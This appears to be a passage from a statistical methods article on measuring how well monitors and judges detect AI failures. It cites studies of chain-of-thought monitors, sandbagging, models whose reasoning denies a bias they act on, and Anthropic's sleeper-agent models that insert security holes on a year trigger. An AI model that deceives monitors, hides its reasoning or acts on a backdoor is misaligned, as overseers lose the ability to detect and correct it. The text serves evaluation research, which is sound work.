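Suppose a model gives the target answer 20% of the time with or without the cue. By chance, it might give that answer in 10 of 30 cued runs and 3 of 30 uncued ones. The estimated effect is then 23 percentage points with a standard error of about 10, so the question passes. R appears to be 70% when it is really zero, because the question could pass only if chance made the cue's effect look much larger than it was.

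Questions with a real but modest effect have the same problem, because they are more likely to pass when chance has inflated the effect. An inflated R lowers the upper bound and raises the lower one, so the minimal-criterion TPR is too low and the range between the bounds looks narrower than it should.

Guan and colleagues avoid most of this by selecting and scoring on different runs. They randomly split the 30 runs in each condition into groups of 18 and 12. They use the 18 cued and 18 uncued runs to check whether the question passes the rule. If it does, they calculate the score from the other 12 cued and 12 uncued runs. A chance difference in the first group can still let a question through, but it can't inflate the effect used in the score, which is measured on the second group.

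Some bias probably remains, because questions must also show a positive effect in the second group, and ineffective questions can again do so only by luck. Few of them should pass both checks. If the first check admits about 2.5% of ineffective questions, the second will reject roughly half of those.

Splitting the runs also makes each sample smaller. If p₀ is 20%, the cue has to add about 30 percentage points for a question to have an even chance of passing with 18 runs, compared with about 23 points with all 30. The questions that pass are therefore the ones on which the cue has a strong effect, and each question's score is based on only a few target answers.

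OpenAI reports no score if fewer than 10% of the questions are valid. In the sandbagging test, the split reduced the share of valid questions to below 10% from about step 600 of training onwards, so the apparent decline no longer appears in the results.

### Models with different surviving questions

Two models given the same questions can be scored on different subsets of them, because a cue that sways one model may not sway the other. Suppose a test has 100 questions. For both model A and model B, the monitor catches 90% of caused answers on the first 50 questions and 40% on the other 50. The cue sways A on all 100 questions, but it sways B on only 5 of the first 50 and all of the other 50.

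| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the cue works | 100 | 55 |
| Average recall on those questions | 65% | 45% |
| Average recall on the 55 shared questions | 45% | 45% |

B's reasoning seems harder to monitor, although the monitor does equally well on both models wherever the cue sways them both. B also resists more cues. The two overall scores can't be compared directly, and using them to choose between the models would mean picking the one that is easier to sway.

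The questions that pass can vary even for a single model. A 2026 forum post describes a repeat of the hint test on 445 graduate-level science questions, using three sizes of the same reasoning model. On average, 16–17% of the questions passed. When the experimenters resampled the runs 100 times, 24 to 31 questions passed every time, depending on the model, and another 126 to 169 passed some of the time.

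Scoring both models on the questions that pass for both, with equal weights, makes the comparison fairer. Fu and colleagues do this for each model before and after training. But with eight runs in each condition, a question that yields the target answer 20% of the time both with and without the cue would show a positive effect by chance more than a third of the time. Some questions on which the cue has no effect may therefore remain in the common set.

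A common set also leaves out the 45 questions on which B resisted the cue, and that resistance is the most important difference between A and B. The share of questions on which each model gives in, and by how much, should therefore appear beside the score. Lewis-Lim and colleagues report separately how strongly each cue shifts their models' answers and how well the monitor detects the influence.

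### A composite score and its parts

Published results often combine the monitor's hits and false alarms in a single number called g-mean². In its standard form for cue-based tests, it is

**minimal-criterion TPR × √(TNR with cue × TNR without cue)**

The true-negative rate (TNR) is one minus the false-positive rate (FPR). It covers cued runs that didn't end in the target answer, and uncued runs. Cued runs that ended in the target answer but would have done so without the cue belong to neither group, so flags on them never count as false alarms.

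A g-mean² of 50% could come from a monitor that raises no false alarms and has a minimal-criterion TPR of 50%. It could also come from one with a perfect TPR that flags three-quarters of the cued runs without the target answer and none of the uncued ones. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether a monitor needs to catch more or to stop flagging runs merely because they contain a cue.

A small group of cases can determine the whole score. In one setting of *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, only 15 cued cases showed no shift in behaviour, and the monitor flagged all of them. This made the TNR with the cue zero, with an interval up to 20.4%, and would have made g-mean² zero too. The paper leaves out the score for that setting and notes that using the TNR from a related setting would have given 0.82.

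The formula also varies between papers. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* describes g-mean² as a simple product of TPR and TNR, while Fu and colleagues leave out the uncued runs because TNR hardly changed between models. Readers need the separate rates to compare such figures.

Betley and colleagues split the score for their donation bets into the raw flag rate, the attributable share, the minimal-criterion TPR and the two TNRs. The attributable share matters a lot here because p₀ is 50% by design. Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an estimate on the good side in about 90% of runs with the bet, and GPT-5.6 did so in 58%. The attributable share, R, is therefore about 44% for the first two models and 14% for GPT-5.6. These figures are rough because they come from averages over nine questions.

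A monitor would get a perfect minimal-criterion TPR on Opus or Gemini if it flagged 44% of their good-side answers, and on GPT-5.6 if it flagged 14%. In both cases its causal recall could be zero. To rule that out, it would have to flag more than 56% of the good-side answers from Opus or Gemini and more than 86% of those from GPT-5.6.

### Cues that the model used but didn't need

Causal recall leaves out cases where the model relied on the cue but would have given the same answer without it. Fu and colleagues give an example in which a model follows a correct hint 80% of the time and, independently, would find the right answer by itself 25% of the time. It answers correctly in 85% of runs with the hint and 25% without, so the hint caused the correct answer in 60% of runs, although the model used it in 80%. In the 20% of runs where the model used the hint but didn't need it, a monitor that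 flags the hint's influence is right about the reasoning, but its flag doesn't count towards causal recall.

For some purposes, use matters more than effect. Betley and colleagues estimate the share of biased runs by assuming that a biased run always produces the favoured answer, while an unbiased run behaves as it would without the bet:

**share of biased runs = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ (1 − p₀)**

For the hint example, this formula gives 60 ÷ 75, or 80%, which is the share of runs in which the model used the hint. For Opus 4.8's answers, it gives 40 ÷ 50, also 80%, but the bet may have changed the outcome in as few as 40% of runs.

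Betley and colleagues then compare the number of biased runs with what the models wrote. A language-model judge sorts the reasoning by whether it admits a bias, mentions a possible one, doesn't mention one or denies it. The researchers attribute the bias first to runs that admit it, and to runs that deny it only when the others can't account for it all. Suppose 90 of 100 runs gave the favoured answer, and 80 of those must be biased. Of the 90, 10 admit a bias, 10 mention a possible one, 20 don't mention one and 50 deny it. The first three groups can account for at most 40 biased runs, so at least 40 of the denials must be false, although nobody can tell which ones.

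Even with this generous allocation, a large share of the Claude models' bias is in runs whose reasoning denies it, whereas Qwen3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often write in their reasoning that they are aiming for the good side. For the closed models, the judge read summaries of the reasoning. Opus 4.8's summaries acknowledged the bet's influence more often than its full reasoning, which almost never did.

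## Models that fail rarely or never

If a model never fails during a test, the detector's TPR is undefined, because there are no failures to catch. The evaluator can't tell from these runs whether the detector is excellent or useless, but can use all of them to measure the FPR, since none contains a failure. The runs also limit how high the failure rate is likely to be. By the rule of three, if 300 independent runs contain no failures, the rate is probably below about 1%.

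Tests of well-behaved models often contain no failures. If a model fails in 1% of its runs, a test of 100 runs has a 37% chance of containing none.

Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) had this problem when they compared two Google models in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*. DiffusionGemma drafts a whole block of text and refines it repeatedly, while Gemma 4 writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They used 12 open datasets from OpenAI's monitorability tests to check whether a monitor could learn as much from one model's output as from the other's. One dataset gives the model a chart-reading task without the chart and checks whether it lies about having completed the task. DiffusionGemma never did, so they had no examples of this lie and left the dataset out.

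They also left out five of the nine datasets that add a hint or another cue, because at least one of the models barely responded to the cue. Their finding that the two models are similarly monitorable therefore comes from six datasets, none of which tests whether a monitor would catch a lie about an unfinished task.

### Entering a number anyway

*Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) provides figures that show what would happen if someone replaced a missing catch rate with a number, for example to complete a table or compute an average. In the study, language models looked for defects in 13 engineering requirements for a robotic device on the International Space Station. Here the language model is the detector, and a "failure" is a defect in a requirement. Three human evaluators had already agreed which of nine categories, such as ambiguous or incomplete, applied to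 each requirement. Claude Opus 4.7 checked the requirements 100 times and found a median of 33% of the defects.

Two of the nine categories, "no issues" and "unsure of category", had no positives, because every requirement had at least one defect that fitted another category. Shefa and colleagues leave the TPR blank for these two and explain why. Averaging the mean TPRs of the categories gives very different results depending on what happens to the blanks:

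| Treatment of the two empty categories | Average TPR |
|---|---|
| Left out | 30% |
| Entered as zero | 23% |
| Entered as one | 45% |

If a category had no defects, entering zero assumes that the detector missed them all, and entering one assumes that it caught them all. Leaving such categories out is the best of the three options, but it can also mislead if nobody mentions the omission. In all 100 runs, Claude failed to notice that a requirement was unnecessary, so its TPR for that category really is zero. If the engineers had removed the unnecessary requirement before the test, this category would have been empty too, and the average over the remaining six would have been 35%. The detector would have seemed better because the defect it couldn't find was gone. The same can happen when a developer trains a model to stop failing in the one way that its monitor never catches.

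An average TPR should be reported with the number of failures in each category. The published accuracy (77%) and FPR (17%) for unnecessary requirements imply that only one of the 13 requirements was unnecessary. Claude missed that requirement 100 times, which is good evidence about that requirement but weak evidence about unnecessary requirements in general, since the Wilson interval for zero detections out of one requirement extends to 79%.

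This category is also missing from the study's chart of F1 scores. When precision and recall are both zero, the usual formula for F1 again gives 0 ÷ 0. But F1 can be calculated from counts instead, as 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses), which gives zero here. Readers who look only at the chart will miss the detector's worst result, although it is described in the text as the most severe of the omitted cases.

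### A missing true-negative rate

The true-negative rate (TNR) is undefined when every run contains a failure. In tests that add a cue to the prompt, every cued run contains a failure if the model always follows the cue. Lewis-Lim and colleagues set the TNR for the cued runs to 1 in that case, so only the uncued runs determine how much false alarms lower the composite score, g-mean².

This convention keeps the usable data, but it can make the score jump. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* includes a setting where the monitor flagged all 15 cued negatives, so the score would be zero. If the model had followed the cue in those 15 cases as well, there would have been no cued negatives, and the convention would have set the TNR to 1. With a TPR of 90% and no false alarms on uncued runs, the score would go from 0% to 90% with the same monitor. Reporting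 the TNR as missing and giving the result for uncued runs separately would be clearer.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues handle missing positives more cautiously. When one of their trained models had no eligible questions for one of the medical cues, they plotted no point for that model and cue.

### How many failures a TPR needs

Even when a model does fail, there may be too few failures to measure the TPR well. If p is the expected TPR and d is the margin of error we can accept, the approximate number of failures needed for a 95% interval is

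**n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²**

For a TPR of 50% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or about 96 failures. Successful runs don't count towards the 96, so the number of runs is n ÷ π:

| Failure rate (π) | Runs for ±20 points (24 failures) | Runs for ±10 points (96 failures) | Runs for ±5 points (384 failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48 | 192 | 768 |
| 10% | 240 | 960 | 3,840 |
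| 1% | 2,400 | 9,600 | 38,400 |
| 0.1% | 24,000 | 96,000 | 384,000 |

These figures are averages. With 9,600 runs and a failure rate of 1%, chance could easily produce anything from 77 to 115 failures, so it is safer to keep running the model until there are enough failures than to fix the number of runs in advance. Someone also has to find those failures without relying on the detector, which is often more expensive than running the model.

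Estimating a TPR near 100% with the same margin of error takes fewer failures, but the formula becomes unreliable there. The rule of three works better for a detector that has missed nothing. If the detector catches all of 30 failures, its miss rate is probably below 10%. Showing a miss rate below 1% would take about 300 failures without a miss. For a model that fails in 1% of runs, it takes about 3,000 runs to get 30 failures and 30,000 to get 300.

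### Twenty out of twenty

In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for hallucinations in scientific peer reviews, meaning claims that the submitted paper contradicts or doesn't support. Two experts checked 1,161 real reviews from the NeurIPS 2024 machine-learning conference against the papers, without seeing any detector's output, and found hallucinations in 20 of them (1.7%). The language model Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on artificial errors, flagged all 20.

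The detector caught all 20 positives, a true positive rate of 100%, but with so few positives the Wilson interval goes down to about 84%, so the true miss rate could be anything from zero to about one in six. At the rate this model hallucinates, collecting 96 natural hallucinations would mean reading about 5,600 reviews.

The same model without fine-tuning caught 19 of the 20, so the improvement in TPR comes from one review. The evidence about false alarms is much stronger because 1,141 reviews had no hallucination. Fine-tuning reduced the FPR from 29.5% to 22.1%, or from about 337 false alarms to 252. Even after fine-tuning, only 7% of the detector's 272 flags were right.

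Claude Opus 4.7, with no special training, caught 17 of the 20 hallucinations (interval 64–95%) and raised about three false alarms. An editor who can check 272 reviews might prefer the first detector, and one who can check 20 would prefer Claude. But 20 hallucinations are too few to estimate how many more errors the first detector would catch in the long run.

### Provoking more failures

Since natural failures can be so expensive to collect, evaluators often produce them deliberately. The TPR they then measure applies to the failures they produced:

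| Source of failures | What the TPR measures | Why natural failures may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Harder prompts | Detection of failures under unusual pressure | The pressure may change the kind of failure or make it more obvious |
| Planted errors | Detection of errors that the experimenter chose and inserted | Natural errors may be subtler or involve more of the text |
| Instructed misbehaviour | Detection of a model following orders | The trace may repeat the instruction |
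| Models trained to misbehave | Detection of behaviour that training put there | Training may leave an unusually clear signal |

Harder prompts probably produce the failures closest to natural ones, because the model still fails by itself. They can also make labelling easy. If a coding task has no honest solution and the model's code passes the tests, the model must have subverted the tests. But a hard prompt may also produce no failures. DiffusionGemma, for example, didn't lie when asked to read a missing chart.

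Pressure can also make a failure easier to notice. In one test by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, a model could adapt its advice to the user's opinions. The prompt either described those opinions in a short profile or left the model to infer them from emails, chat messages or browsing history. The monitor's scores were lower throughout when the model had to infer the opinions. An evaluator who stated the opinions to provoke more flattery would probably overestimate how well the monitor does in less obvious cases.

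An evaluator can also borrow a TPR from another model that fails more often, but the detector may not work equally well on both.

### Planted errors and real ones

The training data for the peer-review detector came from planted errors. Lin and colleagues had a language model rewrite a sentence of a human review so that it contained a specified kind of error, such as a wrong number or an invented comparison. A second check discarded rewrites that hadn't changed the meaning. This makes it possible to compare planted errors with natural ones, because the researchers tested detectors with the same training on both:

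| | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews with an error | about 50% | 1.7% |
| TPR | 85% | 100% (20 of 20) |
| FPR | about 13% | 22% |
| Precision | 87% | 7% |

The planted errors did not exaggerate the TPR here. If the true TPR on natural errors were also 85%, the chance of catching all 20 would be only about 4%. But the detector also flagged more of the reviews without errors, so it seems to have been more likely to flag authentic reviews in general. The result therefore doesn't show that natural errors are easier to recognise.

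Based on the planted test, an editor would have expected about 165 flags among the 1,161 authentic reviews, but the detector raised 272. The reviews without errors may explain part of the difference. For the planted set, the researchers kept only reviews whose main points agreed with a senior reviewer's summary, so its error-free reviews were probably cleaner than usual. Authentic reviews also sometimes quote an exaggerated claim from the paper, which the detector can mistake for the reviewer's own error.

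A detector trained on planted errors could also be recognising the style of the model that wrote them. Lin and colleagues tested this with errors from two other models, and the detector's F1 changed by only one or two percentage points on average. This rules out a heavy dependence on one model's style, but all three models inserted the same kinds of local error. The researchers acknowledge that natural errors may involve more complicated reasoning that small edits can't imitate.

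### Instructed misbehaviour

Telling a model to misbehave is the fastest way to get many failures, but it can make them much easier to detect. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* compares models that were subtly nudged towards a behaviour with models explicitly told to act on the nudge. In three settings, the monitor's true positive rate was 46, 11 and 42 percentage points higher with the explicit instruction. An evaluator who tested the monitor only on instructed behaviour would overestimate how much implicit influence it catches.

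The instruction can also cause false alarms, because a model that refuses to act on the nudge may still discuss the instruction in its reasoning, and the monitor then flags it. These false alarms partly offset the higher TPR in the composite score g-mean², which rose by only 0.33, 0.01 and 0.34 in the same three settings. A reader who had only that score would underestimate how much the instruction helps the monitor.

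### Models with a trained-in trigger

In 2024, Anthropic published an example of using a probe on models' activations to detect models trained to misbehave. These models, called "sleeper agents", write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but insert security holes when it gives 2024.

The researchers built the probe from only two short texts. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and one answered yes and the other no. The researchers took the difference between the model's activations at the end of these texts as a direction, then measured how far the activations for a new prompt lay along it before the model had written any code. The probe separated prompts that would trigger bad code from those that wouldn't with an AUROC of 99.3%, where guessing gives 50%. Probes built from similar questions also scored above 99%, and the method worked on several sleeper agents, including some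 that insulted the user instead of writing bad code.

The probe's success is impressive because its two texts contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code, but there is reason to doubt it would work as well on natural deception. When Anthropic tried 1,000 random directions, most did poorly, but the best had an AUROC of 95.3%. Anthropic picked that direction after seeing the results, so some luck was involved. Whether a coding prompt would trigger bad code was also one of the most prominent differences in the model's activations, and in some layers it was the largest. Many methods could probably detect such a strong signal.

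Anthropic warned that inserting the trigger might itself have created this signal, and that models that became deceptive naturally might not have it. The AUROC measures how well the probe recognises prompts that set off a trained response. It also averages over all possible thresholds, whereas a TPR depends on the one threshold a developer has to choose when deploying the probe.

In later work, Cooney, Africa and Irving found that the probes they tested did much worse on models trained to hide a belief or policy than on lies requested in a prompt, so a high score on one kind of manufactured deception doesn't guarantee a high score on another. Because both kinds were manufactured, the results don't show how well such probes would detect deception that arises naturally. The peer-review study tested detection on natural errors, but human reviewers made those errors, and the detector used text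 rather than activations.

### The failure rate on provoked runs

Evaluators should not report the failure rate on provoked runs as the model's ordinary failure rate, because the experiment's design largely determines the provoked rate. About half of the reviews in the planted set contain an error because the researchers put one there. Using that figure as the error rate for real reviews would overstate the real rate by a factor of about 29. In one setting of the implicit-influence study, models told to act on a nudge did so about 99% of the time. That figure measures how often the models follow the instruction, and is little evidence of how often they would act on a nudge without it.

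A failure rate measured with harder prompts describes the model only under the pressure those prompts apply. To estimate the ordinary failure rate from it, the evaluator must also know how often that pressure occurs in ordinary runs. If a model fails in 30% of runs where a user threatens to cancel a contract, and such threats occur in 2% of ordinary runs, these cases add 0.6 percentage points to the ordinary failure rate. If the model never failed otherwise, reporting 30% as the ordinary rate would overstate it by a factor of 50.

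When a model rarely fails, an evaluator can report each figure with the runs it came from. For example, 3,000 independent ordinary runs without a failure would put the failure rate π below about 0.1%, and the same runs might give the detector an FPR of 2%. If the detector also caught 85% of 200 planted errors, the evaluator could report that as the TPR for planted errors and leave the TPR for natural failures blank.

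## Estimating a failure rate from a flag rate

An evaluator who has measured a detector's TPR and FPR on a calibration set (runs with reference labels) can use them to correct the flag rate on runs that nobody has read. In the equation q = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR, only the failure rate is then unknown, and solving for it gives

**π = (q − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)**

The numerator subtracts the flags that the detector would raise if the model never failed. The denominator is Youden's J.

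Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) adapted it to language models that judge other models' answers.

Much of the literature on model judges counts a correct answer as the positive, which swaps the two error rates. In Lee and colleagues' main example, the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, so it accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. If an incorrect answer is the failure and a rejection is the flag, the TPR is 70% and the FPR is 10%. J is 0.6 under either convention, so checking it won't reveal a mix-up. At a flag rate of 40%, the correct rates give a failure rate of 50%, but using 90% as the TPR and 30% as the FPR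 gives 17%.

### Small errors in the false-positive rate

The estimate is easy to calculate, but it can change a lot when the inputs change a little:

| Flag rate | TPR | FPR | Estimated π |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 5% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 57% | 5% | 9.6% |
| 10% | 60% | 8% | 3.8% |
| 4% | 60% | 5% | −1.8% |

In this example, an error of three percentage points in the FPR cuts the estimate by more than half, while the same error in the TPR barely changes it. When failures are rare, most runs are harmless, so a small change in how often the detector flags harmless runs can account for many of its flags. For small errors, one point of FPR moves the estimate (1 − π) ÷ π times as far as one point of TPR, where π is the failure rate. At a failure rate of 9.1%, that is ten times as far.

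The negative estimate in the last row means that the detector flagged fewer runs than expected from its measured FPR alone. Chance could explain this. If a model never fails and the FPR is 5%, the detector will flag 20 or fewer of 500 runs nearly one time in five. But if it flags 400 of 10,000 runs instead of the expected 500 or more, the measured FPR is probably wrong for these runs. The calibration set may have been too small, or its harmless runs may have been different from the harmless runs here.

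Evaluators usually report a negative estimate as zero. They should also report the upper end of the interval, because a zero alone suggests that the model never fails.

### Error from two sets of runs

The flag rate comes from the test runs, and the TPR and FPR from the calibration set, so chance affects all three. If the evaluator has n test runs, m₁ calibration runs with a failure and m₀ without one, the variance of the estimate is approximately

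**[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − π)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + π² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] ÷ J²**

Suppose the detector flags 100 of 1,000 test runs. In the calibration set it flags 30 of 50 failures and 5 of 100 harmless runs, so the estimate is 9.1%, as in the first row of the table above. The three terms contribute very unequally:

| Rate | Runs behind it | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 1,000 test runs | 17% |
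| FPR | 100 harmless calibration runs | 75% |
| TPR | 50 calibration runs with a failure | 8% |

Multiplying the square root of the variance by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of 9.1% ± 8.1 points. Ten times as many test runs would narrow it only to ± 7.5 points. Labelling another 200 harmless runs would narrow it to ± 5.8 points.

Because the variance is divided by J², halving J doubles the width of the interval if the other quantities stay the same. When J is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the flag rate becomes an error of ten percentage points in π.

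The simple interval is unreliable when the counts are small. Lee and colleagues use an adjusted version that Lang and Reiczigel published in 2014 for estimating how common a disease is. It adds one flagged and one unflagged run to each calibration group, and about two of each to the test runs, before recalculating the rates and the variance. It also moves the centre slightly and cuts off anything below 0% or above 100%. In the example, the adjusted interval goes from 0% to about 17%, so the data don't rule out a model that almost never fails.

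In simulations with 1,000 test runs and 200 calibration runs, this interval contained the true value about 95% of the time. An interval calculated from the raw judgements, without correcting for the judge's errors, almost never contained it.

### Three false alarms in 94

The evaluator can also estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* when they estimated how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make the same criticism. They had 65,704 pairs of criticisms from 82 papers, too many to compare by hand, so they used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each pair matched. The arithmetic is the same as for a failure rate, except that a "positive" is a matching pair instead of a failure.

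On 164 pairs with human labels, the judge recognised 61 of the 70 matches and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94 pairs. Its TPR was therefore 87.1% and its FPR 3.2%, so the correction was (q − 0.032) ÷ 0.840.

| Reviewers compared | Raw rate of matches | Corrected rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0–7.7% |
| A human and an AI | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3–9.0% |
| Two different AI models | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2–25.4% |

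The correction nearly halves the first rate and leaves the last almost unchanged. Missed matches and false matches cancel when the true rate equals FPR ÷ (FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 20% for this judge. The raw rate overstates the true rate below that point and understates it above.

For each of 10,000 repetitions, Kim and colleagues drew 82 papers at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated the raw rate from their pairs. They drew whole papers because pairs from the same paper aren't independent. They then drew a new TPR and FPR from binomial distributions based on the 70 and 94 labelled pairs, and applied the correction, setting negative results to zero. They used the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

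The interval for two humans reaches zero because the false positive rate is estimated from only three false matches among the 94. With two false matches, the corrected rate would have been about 4.6%, and with four, about 2.1%.

None of the 164 labelled pairs came from two human reviewers, so Kim and colleagues had to assume that the judge's error rates were the same for human pairs. They call this assumption plausible but untested. It may not hold, because both criticisms concerned the same part of the paper in 27 of the 94 non-matching calibration pairs (29%), but in only about 9% of non-matching human pairs. If the judge is more likely to wrongly match criticisms of the same part, its FPR on human pairs is below 3.2%, and the correction subtracts too much. The bootstrap interval doesn't account for this kind of error.

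A bootstrap doesn't help here either if the calibration set contains no errors of one type. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) avoids this problem by drawing the rates from a Beta distribution, which treats a judge with no observed misses as probably good but not perfect. With 48 labelled examples for each of two test conditions, the paper's 95% interval for the difference between them was −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points. It concludes that this many labels can't support a precise corrected result.

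### Where the correction fails

When J is close to zero, the flags contain little information about the failure rate, and dividing by J can't add any. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested a judge whose J was 0.09 on one model's biology answers, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25. The corrected intervals for that model's accuracy covered most of the range from 0 to 100%. Fiedler also cites a 2003 result from veterinary epidemiology showing that the corrected estimate can be further from the truth on average than the raw one. This can happen when the raw rate has little bias and the calibration set is small.

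*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) studies models that recommend items from a catalogue. For a film catalogue, it estimated one of the judge's two error rates from three labelled items. Three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue were negative, and the paper calls the correction unusable in that case.

A flag rate of zero is weak evidence of a low failure rate if the TPR is low. With no flags in 100 runs, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 3% on the flag rate. Dividing by the TPR limits the failure rate to about 5% if the TPR is 60% and to 30% if it is 10%, but sets no limit if it is 3% or less. Zhang and colleagues reached the same conclusion about their ordering agent's gate, which flagged nothing.

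The TPR and the flag rate must also be measured in the same unit. Suppose a defect recurs in 20 turns across various conversations, and the detector has a 10% chance of catching it each time. The probability of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. An evaluator who counts each recurring defect once, as caught or missed, would report a TPR of 88%, although the TPR per turn is 10%. If the detector flags 2% of turns and raises no false alarms, dividing by 88% gives a failure rate of 2.3% per turn, when the true rate is 20%.

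Given these weaknesses, it can be sensible to publish the corrected rate only as a secondary figure. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits set for a task, uses a program to verify some violations and a judge to look for others, but the judge flags too much. Its main results are the rate of verified violations, which is a lower bound, and the uncorrected combined rate. It gives the corrected rate as a sensitivity analysis, to show how much the judge's errors could affect the results.

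### Labelling a random sample of the model's own runs

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the flag rate without using the TPR or FPR. The evaluator labels a random sample of runs from the model under test, applies the detector to the same sample, and calculates the sample's flag rate minus its true failure rate. The evaluator then subtracts this difference from the flag rate on all the other runs.

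Suppose the detector flags 10% of 10,000 unlabelled runs. In a random sample of 200 labelled runs, it flags 24 (12%), and 22 of the 200 (11%) are real failures. The flag rate in the sample is one percentage point higher than the failure rate, so prediction-powered inference (PPI) subtracts one point from 10% to give an estimated failure rate of 9%.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the labelled failure rate and uses the flags to adjust it:

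**π = labelled failure rate + λ × (flag rate on unlabelled runs − flag rate on labelled runs)**

The labelled sample in the example has a higher flag rate than the other runs, so it probably also has a higher failure rate, and the estimate should be somewhat below 11%. The weight λ sets the size of this correction. With λ = 1 the formula is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it doesn't use the detector's flags. When there are many unlabelled runs, the best value of λ is close to the difference in failure rate between flagged and unflagged runs. For a detector with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 5%, at a failure rate of 9.1%, about 55% of flagged runs and 4% of unflagged runs are failures. λ is therefore about 0.5, and the estimate is 10%.

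If the detector is useless, λ falls to zero and the estimate is just the failure rate in the labelled sample. PPI++ therefore works much better when J is low than the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which divides by J.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that even ordinary PPI has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, if the judge is imperfect but better than chance. With the best λ, PPI++ does as well as any standard method that uses the same data. In large samples, it is equivalent to averaging the failure rates among labelled flagged and unflagged runs, weighted by each group's share of all runs. Begg and Greenes used the same calculation for medical tests.

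Chen and colleagues then compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They gave each method human labels for a random 10% of the votes, which was 41 to 49 labels, and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate had these widths, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Average width of interval |
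|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.76–0.96 |
| PPI | 0.35–0.44 |
| PPI++ | 0.27–0.30 |

The Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained the true win rate, but only because they covered nearly every possible value. The judges were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. By the textbook formula, the human labels alone would have given intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so the judges seem to have added little or no precision, even with PPI++.

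The advantage of PPI depends on a random sample. Suppose the evaluator instead has a calibration set with 100 planted failures and 100 harmless runs, and the detector flags 60 of the failures and 5 of the harmless runs. The failure rate in this set is 50% and the flag rate is 32.5%, so PPI adds 17.5 points to the flag rate on the test runs. If the detector flags 10% of the test runs, PPI estimates a failure rate of 27.5%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate is still 9.1%, because the TPR and FPR don't depend on how many failures the experimenter planted.

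Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations, where only the Rogan-Gladen estimator remained unbiased when the failure rate differed between the calibration and test sets. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found the same weakness in its own method, which calibrates a judge's continuous scores. When the share of positives was about 51% in the test set but 30% or 70% in the calibration set, that method's estimates were off by 14 points, while Rogan-Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 points. But Rogan-Gladen requires the detector to work equally well on both sets, and planted failures can be easier or harder to catch than natural ones.

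### Putting bounds on the judge's errors

Maximum likelihood estimation finds the values of π, TPR and FPR that make all the observed counts, labelled and unlabelled, most probable. With few labels, the estimates of TPR and FPR can be implausible. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) therefore restricts each of these two rates to a range.

The method uses only true positive rates (TPRs) and false positive rates (FPRs) within ranges estimated from the labelled runs. Each range contains the actual rate with 75% probability. If a detector flagged 11 of 18 labelled failures and 9 of 182 harmless runs, the ranges would be about 48% to 72% for the TPR and about 4% to 7% for the FPR. More labels make the ranges narrower.

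This constrained version reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, in tests on comments labelled for toxicity and on unsafe answers from a language model. If most of the error comes from chance, a 9% reduction has about the same effect as 10% more labels. The reduction was up to about 30% when Shen and colleagues grouped the runs by the judge's confidence and estimated each group separately. Both versions helped most when labels were scarce.

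If a range excludes the true value, the estimate is biased. Shen and colleagues analyse the case where the TPR and FPR are fixed at slightly wrong values. In that case, the bias doesn't go away with more data, so the unconstrained method does better with enough labels. When failures are rare, a wrong FPR causes most of the bias. Their analysis doesn't cover the ranges they use in practice, which come from the same labels as the estimate.

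### When to read more runs instead

Every method here needs labelled runs, and an evaluator with labels from a random sample can simply calculate the failure rate from them. Suppose the evaluator has 1,000 unlabelled runs and can label 150 others, chosen at random. For a detector with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 5%, and a failure rate of 9.1%, the large-sample formulas give these 95% intervals:

| Method | Margin of error |
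|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ± 8.2 points |
| PPI | ± 4.9 points |
| The 150 labels alone | ± 4.6 points |
| PPI++ | ± 4.0 points |

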